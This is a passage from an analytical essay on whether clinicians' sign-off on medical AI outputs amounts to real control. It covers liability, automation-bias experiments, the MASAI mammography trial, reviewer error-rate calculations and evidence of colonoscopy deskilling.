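In England the hospital usually pays the damages for an employee's negligence, so the doctor may lose no money. But the hospital pays on the basis that she was at fault, and that finding can do her lasting harm. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in accidents sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and some kill themselves. Many recover partly by learning from the mistake and changing how they work. If nobody can tell a doctor why the software was wrong, she may learn nothing from the mistake except to stop using the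 software.

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a related fear from Medical Protection, an organisation that protects doctors against claims, that a doctor might be accused of negligence for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in saying so, and Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed himself as "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. So far their argument rests more on the structure of the law than on decided cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

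### Why people make poor supervisors

Ben Green makes a broader case against sign-off in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do well. They also make bad algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can then blame the front-line employee.

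Green was not writing about hospitals, where the reviewer usually has years of relevant training and has often met the patient, but the second flaw he identifies is easy to imagine there. A hospital that would never let a weak sepsis model act alone might buy it if a doctor will check every alert. Green's warning also remains current. Spatola (2026) finds in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

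In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that health care relies too heavily on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe, and they look for designs that would help people stay alert.

Accurate models make careful review harder. Suppose a model is wrong once in every 200 outputs and a doctor reviews 40 a day. She will see about one error in a five-day week. If each review takes three minutes, she spends ten hours on reviews for every error she has a chance to catch. The likely result is what a brief on diagnostic safety from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls *vigilance decrement*, a gradual loss of attention when a system rarely fails. According to the brief, clinicians may also look less closely at an output that confirms what they already suspected, and time pressure makes them more likely to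 rely on automation.

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, author of *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), thinks the wider system of safeguards depends on clinician review, which is itself fragile. According to the summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), national regulators leave much of the checking to hospitals and clinicians. Small and poorly funded hospitals often lack the staff to test a system themselves, so they rely on their doctors too. Doctors at these hospitals also tend to be the most rushed, so review is probably weakest where patients depend on it most. Christopher Myers, a business professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls the burden on physicians "almost superhuman".

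The argument shows that a hospital can't count a sign-off as control until it has checked that the person signing can catch the system's errors. It doesn't show that clinicians catch none. In experiments, how often clinicians follow wrong advice varies considerably with the task and their experience.

### What would make a review real

One response is to keep clinician review but redesign it. In a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The thyroid case suggests that the reviewer must also not suffer for using that authority.

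Time is the easiest of these to check. Forty reviews at three minutes each take two hours. If the rota allows only twenty minutes for them, the hospital has in effect decided that most outputs will go unreviewed, regardless of its policy.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the model. A radiologist has the scan, and a doctor who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient. But someone who sees only a score and the software's explanation of it can check little more than whether the two agree. The reviewer should ideally record her own view before seeing the model's, as with an AI second opinion.

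Authority means being able to change what happens to the patient before it happens. A nurse who can only type a disagreement into a box after the system has cancelled an appointment does not have it. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, adds that clinicians need a way to escalate problems, and warns against settling responsibility by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says hospitals should state who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it.

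Removing the penalty for overriding is harder, because much of it comes from outside the software. A hospital can at least follow Omeljančiuk and colleagues and make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. It can also promise to support a doctor who recorded a good reason for rejecting an output, even if the output later proves right. The endocrinologist would still fear a lawsuit, but she would no longer expect her employer to treat the override as evidence against her.

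Some redesigns change the doctor's task. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes software should stop recommending insulin and instead predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack, so that doctor and patient can decide together. Price advises giving clinicians clear, limited roles in the short term. The endocrinologist, for example, might be responsible for checking that the image is good enough and that the patient has had no earlier thyroid surgery, while someone else monitors how often the tool is wrong.

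A hospital could find out whether its reviews work by occasionally giving reviewers old cases in which it knows the system's output was wrong and counting how many of the errors they catch. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians override a system as a possible safety indicator, but nobody has yet validated the measure. It would also be hard to interpret alone, because doctors who never override a system may have an excellent one or may have stopped checking its output.

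Reviewing an AI's output properly takes time that the AI was supposed to save. A hospital that bought a tool because it had too few radiologists may find that they don't have enough time for this review.

### The case for dropping case review

Price's long-term answer is to stop depending on the individual clinician. He wants regulators to test some systems as independent tools, with minimal clinical oversight, under the conditions of a place with little medical expertise. After approval, experts would check random samples of the results. A system that passed could help patients who have no specialist nearby. A law requiring a specialist's signature may leave those patients without the AI as well.

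Review can also do harm when the model is better than the reviewer. Suppose a doctor catches 30% of a model's wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns 1% of its right ones. If the model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 15 errors and introduces about 10. If it is wrong in only 10, she corrects 3 and still introduces about 10. The three errors she corrects could be more serious than the ten she introduces, but the example shows why review may lose its value as models improve. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can already outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but that such tests cover only part of clinical practice.

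Green rejects simply removing human review. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. By the same reasoning, a hospital that found its clinician review to be poor would need better proof that the system is safe without review before dropping the sign-off.

Even without routine review, patients could still be given a review when they ask for one. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* explains that European data protection law gives people subject to an automated decision based on health data a right to some form of human intervention. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse AI means little unless the patient has a reasonable alternative.

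Some arrangements fall between full clinician review and full autonomy. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a regulatory case study, describes a system for reading prostate scans that rules out cancer in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. This lets radiologists focus on the scans that seem to need their attention, but it doesn't protect a patient whose scan the system misreads with high confidence.

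### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, and treatment works best when the damage is caught early. In a pivotal trial of 900 people with diabetes, which Sánchez reviews, an AI system read photographs of the retina without specialist review. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

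If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, then by these figures the system flags 87 of them and misses 13. It also flags about 84 healthy people. Anyone with a positive result should go on to an eye specialist, so a false alarm usually leads to an extra visit. But the 13 missed patients go home believing their eyes are fine. They make up about 1.6% of the 829 people the system clears. A later screening may find their disease if it develops slowly enough.

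This task suits autonomous use better than most clinical decisions do, because the question is narrow, a specialist examines the positive cases, and many patients would likely get no eye examination otherwise. None of this is true of Dr Parker's decision about the blood thinner.

Makers of autonomous systems can also accept responsibility for results, which few suppliers of decision support do. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company that developed the system in the trial, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its results when clinics use it properly and for its approved purpose. His company has taken out malpractice insurance accordingly. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a similar position, that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. The clinic remains responsible for choosing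 suitable patients and making sure that those with positive results see a specialist.

Similar terms have appeared for prescribing. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company arranged malpractice insurance covering the software. Renewing a prescription is easier than making a diagnosis, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But 250 reviews will reliably reveal only fairly common mistakes. If the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 contain none.

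### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested removing some of the clinician review. In the Swedish breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

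Sánchez brings together the results of the trial's three published analyses. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists found the extra cancers without many more false alarms.

The main worry was that a single reader would miss cancers that a second would have seen. Some of these would appear as *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse, but not that it was better.

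Scaled up to 100,000 women, the results look like this:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 640 | 500 |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 |
| All cancers known by the next screening | 795 | 676 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of cancer, but doctors diagnosed 119 more cases in the AI group. Apart from chance, the difference reflects tumours that standard reading had not yet found. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it exposes women to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Detecting either kind counts towards sensitivity. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it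 cannot show how many of the extra diagnoses helped.

The MASAI trial also supports dropping case review less than it first appears to, because a radiologist still read every scan, usually with the software's marks as a guide. The trial showed, in one country and with one system, that one reader with AI can do at least as well at finding cancer as two readers without it, but it did not test what happens when no radiologist reads the scan.

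### Whether tracing can reach people who never see the patient

The theory allows control from a distance, so the lead scientist at an eye-screening company can satisfy the tracing condition for the decision to release the system if she accepts blame for its failures. She probably knows the system's limits better than a family doctor who signs off on results without being able to check them.

A company's promise to pay is not enough, however, because an insurer can compensate a patient who has lost their sight without anyone at the company understanding what went wrong. To prevent the next injury, the lead scientist must also have the power to withdraw the system.

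Distance makes it harder for her to learn about failures. The clinic will notice false alarms, because specialists report back on the patients it refers. A missed patient may lose sight years later in another town, and nobody may connect the loss with the old result. Price's random checks would help, but they have to be large. Suppose a fault doubles the share of cleared patients who actually have the disease, from 1.6% to 3.2%. A clinic that rechecks 100 of them would expect to find about two missed cases before the fault and three after it, a difference that is almost no evidence of a fault. If it rechecked 1,000, it would expect 16 and 32. Only the company, or a group of clinics, is likely to collect that many. But if the cause is one clinic's dirty camera, the problem may not show up in the pooled figures, so someone at the clinic has to watch for sudden changes in picture quality or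 in the number of patients flagged.

Mammography raises a different problem of tracing, because a radiologist still reads the scan. Suppose a screening programme adopts the MASAI method and a single reader misses a woman's cancer that a second would probably have caught. The radiologist should answer for how carefully she read the scan. Whoever runs the programme is responsible for the decision to use one reader and should explain it to the woman. If the inquiry considers only who signed the report, the radiologist will take the blame for that decision as well as for her reading.

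## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Hospitals that rely on case review assume that doctors will usually notice when an output is wrong. People who defend the use of opaque models also need doctors to notice at least some of the time, because knowing a model's limits helps only if the doctor remembers them when an output appears. People who call sign-off control in name only expect doctors to usually miss the error. Researchers can test the assumption by showing clinicians advice known to be wrong and counting how many follow it.

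### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

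The inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

The suggestions may not have caused the whole difference. Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of those 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. Sánchez also points out that a system in clinical use would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

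In a smaller study, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at a cancer less often and for less time when the AI had missed it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. But missed findings may be more worrying than wrong marks, because a wrong mark at least gives the radiologist something to check.

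Opacity may have little to do with why physicians follow wrong AI advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary tendency to take advice when unsure.

### Physicians trained to question language models

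Training may help clinicians catch wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

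The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the unchanged advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

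These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice gave the right top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. They would then have avoided most of the mistakes, but many fewer than a hospital would want. Some may have avoided them because they didn't consult ChatGPT, which only about 70% of participants did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

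The trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups had access to ChatGPT-4o, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). It also included no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but it cannot show whether the training helped.

Another trial in Pakistan did have an unassisted group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians, also trained in language models. Those who could consult one averaged 71.4% per case, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The 42.6% is lower than the 73.3% from the trial with planted errors, but this is only weak evidence that even flawed advice is better than none, because the two trials tested different physicians, possibly on cases of different difficulty.

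*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether cues about an AI's accuracy make physicians more careful. In the study, 72 trained physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

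The benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large, and the trial cannot show which cue produced it. Other language models are also probably better at detecting a planted error than a mistake that language models tend to share. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green, and the physician might check the recommendation less carefully than she would without the light.

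The cues are still promising, partly because they don't depend on doctors staying constantly vigilant. They can improve tracking by directing a doctor's limited attention to the right cases. But someone then has to understand how both the cues and the original model can fail.

### Whether explanations help

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. If the inspection view is right, explanations in particular should help doctors tell good advice from bad.

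An early test by Jabbour and colleagues had discouraging results. They surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

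*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations, and fell 11.3 points when they used a systematically biased model. Explanations gave clinicians a chance to see that the biased model was responding to the wrong things, but made little difference. With them, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

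Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

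| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Correct diagnoses that radiologists followed | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

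The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list of five, "followed" means the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only when it is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from accepting correct diagnoses more often, and from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it produced the reasoning. When the researchers analyzed only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

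The radiologists also followed 94.0% of the correct diagnoses with faulty reasoning, compared with 90.8% of those with sound reasoning. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, they would probably have followed the diagnoses with faulty reasoning less often.

This matters for Dr Parker, who did not know whether PE-TER had taken her patient's bleeding history into account. An explanation that makes good advice more convincing is useful to her patients on average. But it doesn't help her recognise bad advice, which explanations are supposed to do according to the inspection view.

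Doctors did worst when shown the list of five possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees such a list may stop thinking of other possibilities, even when none of the five fits the patient well.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each read five real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases and wrote down a diagnosis for each before seeing anything from the AI. They then saw the model's ten suggestions, followed by its reasoning, and could change their diagnosis after each step. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, but specialists did not. When the model's list omitted the correct disease, physicians often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. Writing down a diagnosis first did not reliably protect these physicians from a bad list, but it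 is still a good idea because it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice.

### When the doctor and the AI make the same mistake

Rosenbacke and colleagues call it *false confirmation* when a doctor reaches a wrong conclusion and the AI agrees, and *false conflict* when the AI contradicts a doctor who is right. Experiments with planted errors mostly test false conflict, because they measure how often bad advice leads doctors away from an answer they might otherwise have given.

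False confirmation, where the AI agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis, is harder to detect because the doctor doesn't change her mind. Comparing her diagnosis before and after she saw the output would show no effect. But the agreement may make her more confident, so she may cancel a test that would have revealed the mistake. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement also doesn't cover these cases.

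*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives some idea of how often doctors might follow wrong AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while an AI assistant listened. The researchers randomly chose whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions in each consultation. The assistant still produced suggestions when they were hidden, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without having seen its advice.

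When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a diagnosis that matched it 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference suggests that some doctors followed the wrong suggestion, but it may be due to chance (P = .09).

The 38.8% matters in itself because these doctors made the same mistake as the AI without any prompting. If they had then looked at the screen, the AI's advice would have matched their own conclusion. One possible reason for so many shared mistakes is that the assistant's only input was the consultation. A doctor who suspected the wrong disease would ask about its symptoms, so the AI would receive mostly evidence about that disease. An AI that gets its information through the doctor is a less independent check than one that examines the patient's scan or blood results directly.

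The assistant still helped overall. Doctors who could see it had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who could not. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the unaided doctors could not look anything up, as they could in ordinary practice. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the researchers' listed affiliations.

Second opinions on a random sample of cases where the doctor and the AI agreed can reveal when the doctor accepted a wrong answer, but only if the second doctor has seen neither answer. A later biopsy can also reveal this because it provides evidence that neither the first doctor nor the AI had.

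### Evidence that clinicians do catch errors

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of clinicians. The study used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one of nine general cardiologists wrote an assessment alone and another wrote one with help from AMIE, an experimental language-model system from Google. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which.

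The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

AMIE made mistakes that could have caused harm. The cardiologists reported a clinically significant *hallucination*, a statement with no basis in the patient's records, in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations.

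That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, which leave out any hallucinations they missed. Measuring the share they caught would require checking all of AMIE's statements against the records and seeing which false ones remained in the final assessments. The specialists' blind comparison is better evidence because it does not depend on what the cardiologists noticed. It shows that help from AMIE reduced errors overall, though some of the remaining errors may have come from AMIE.

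Doctors also seem not to have copied the AI wholesale in a trial with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes PreA, a system that assisted with consultations. The researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, and could do little better than chance. The result is weaker evidence about how doctors handled wrong advice, since a doctor who followed PreA in the few cases where it was mistaken might leave no pattern that such a test could find.

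Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, reverses the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' decisions. Its tool reads the record as the clinician fills it in and alerts her to possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI supplied the underlying model, so it had an interest in the result.

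When the AI tool only checks a treatment the clinician has already chosen, less depends on her ability to catch the tool's errors. If it fails to raise an alert, the patient usually gets the treatment she chose. A false alert can still persuade the clinician to abandon a good plan, and a lower overall error rate does not show how often that happens. She might also become less careful if she comes to expect the tool to catch her mistakes.

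### How good a reviewer has to be

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to work through difficult vignettes with conventional resources, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. Responses were scored on the quality of diagnostic reasoning, not just on whether the diagnosis was correct. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. In the Pakistani trial with an unassisted group, the model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

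Whether review improves on the AI alone therefore depends on two rates, how many of its errors the reviewers correct and how many of its right answers they spoil. Suppose an AI is right in 92 of 100 cases, and reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of its right answers. They introduce 92 × 0.02 = 1.84 errors. To come out ahead, they must correct more than 1.84 of the AI's 8 errors, or 23%. In general, they must correct more than this share of the errors:

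share of right answers overturned × (AI's right answers ÷ AI's wrong answers)

The share of errors that reviewers must correct to make up for the right answers they overturn rises quickly as the AI improves. If reviewers overturn 2% of right answers, they need to correct 8% of the errors of an AI that is right in 80% of cases, but 98% of the errors of one that is right in 98% of cases. Rejecting a wrong answer does not count as correcting it unless the reviewer also finds the right one.

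The same calculation works for the mammography experiment, where the supposed AI gave 28 right ratings and 12 wrong ones in the main set of 40:

| Radiologists | Right suggestions they overturned | Errors they needed to correct | Errors they did correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 47% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 44% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 41% | 45.5% |

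The researchers had made 30% of the suggestions wrong. The very experienced radiologists rated about 71% of the mammograms correctly, slightly more than the 70% they would have got right by accepting every suggestion. The two less experienced groups got fewer than 70% right.

These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If each error a reviewer corrects would have done three times as much harm as each one she introduces, the threshold in the example of an AI that is right in 92 cases out of 100 falls from 23% to about 8%. A hospital may be right to keep case review because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but it should state how much worse it thinks a missed cancer is.

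Suppose a hospital tests its reviewers on old cases and they correct 12 of 30 errors. The estimated correction rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 58%, which just excludes 23%. The hospital would also have to test them on many correct outputs, because if they overturned 4% of right answers instead of 2%, the threshold would double to 46% and 40% would be too low.

### From test cases to real patients

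Vignettes differ from practice in ways that could make clinicians look worse or better than they are. A doctor reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, ask him another question or wait to see whether he improves, and nobody suffers if she is wrong. She might catch more errors with a real patient.

Clinicians may be unusually alert in an experiment. The physicians in Qazi's trial had on average more than 12 minutes for each case, and those in the group given flawed advice saw errors in half of their cases. In a clinic, where errors are rarer and time is shorter, clinicians would probably be less vigilant.

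Evidence from ordinary care suggests that clinicians catch many errors but far from all. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, mentions an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. These clinicians did better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but the task was different, and they could check the label against the trace itself.

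Good average results also do not show that clinicians catch the software's errors. The radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI support than without it, but they could still have overlooked many of the cancers that the software missed. The experiments with planted errors are therefore best read as showing that clinicians of every level can be misled, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often its own staff would miss its software's errors.

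### What the person in charge has to understand

A physician who has taken a 20-hour course knows that language models make plausible mistakes, and may fully accept that she answers for her diagnoses. She appears to satisfy the tracing condition, which requires her to know that such mistakes happen but not to notice one in the patient at hand. She may therefore still follow a wrong recommendation. Tracking can then fail even though tracing holds, because the arrangement relies on her to catch errors that she misses.

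If a manager higher up the tracing chain approves a diagnostic tool because doctors will check its output, she is relying on the doctors and the tool together. To satisfy tracing for that decision, she has to understand how well they perform together, including how often the doctors correct the tool's errors and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones. The supplier cannot tell her this, since it depends on her own doctors' experience and workload. If nobody at the hospital has tried to find out, nobody satisfies tracing for the decision to rely on the doctors' review, even if every doctor accepts responsibility for her own patients.

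These experiments also affect whom patients may fairly blame. A radiologist who follows one wrong AI suggestion was not obviously careless if very experienced colleagues often do the same under test conditions. She owes the patient an explanation, and she deserves blame if she didn't look at the scan. But a manager who made her the only safeguard without checking whether she could catch the AI's errors has less excuse now that the results are available.

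## Whether routine use of AI erodes clinicians' skill and role

If years of working with AI weaken a doctor's ability to work without it, she will keep missing errors and may not realise it, whereas a doctor who still has her skills may follow one wrong recommendation but catch the next. The tracing condition requires someone who understands what a system can do and can prevent harm, and she must keep that ability for as long as the hospital uses the system. For example, knowing that a program misses flat growths in the bowel protects patients only if the doctor can still find them herself.

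Skill loss also affects who is to blame for errors. A doctor who knowingly lets her skills lapse is responsible for the errors that result, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. But if her hospital leaves the software on for every patient, responsibility lies with whoever decided how much she would practice without it.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, mentions a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. The best measurements of whether clinicians' performance does decline come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera.

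### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, using only days when it was off. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

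The study's main measure was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

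Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the picture while AI was on, though this doesn't show that the habit continues once the AI is off.

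The doctors found 0.062 *advanced* adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. If their detection got worse, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare in the study to be sure.

### Rival explanations

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One such change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.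 The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The results from the AI-on days also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 trials, with detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If AI helps that much, the lower rate on AI-on days suggests that the patients or the workload had changed.

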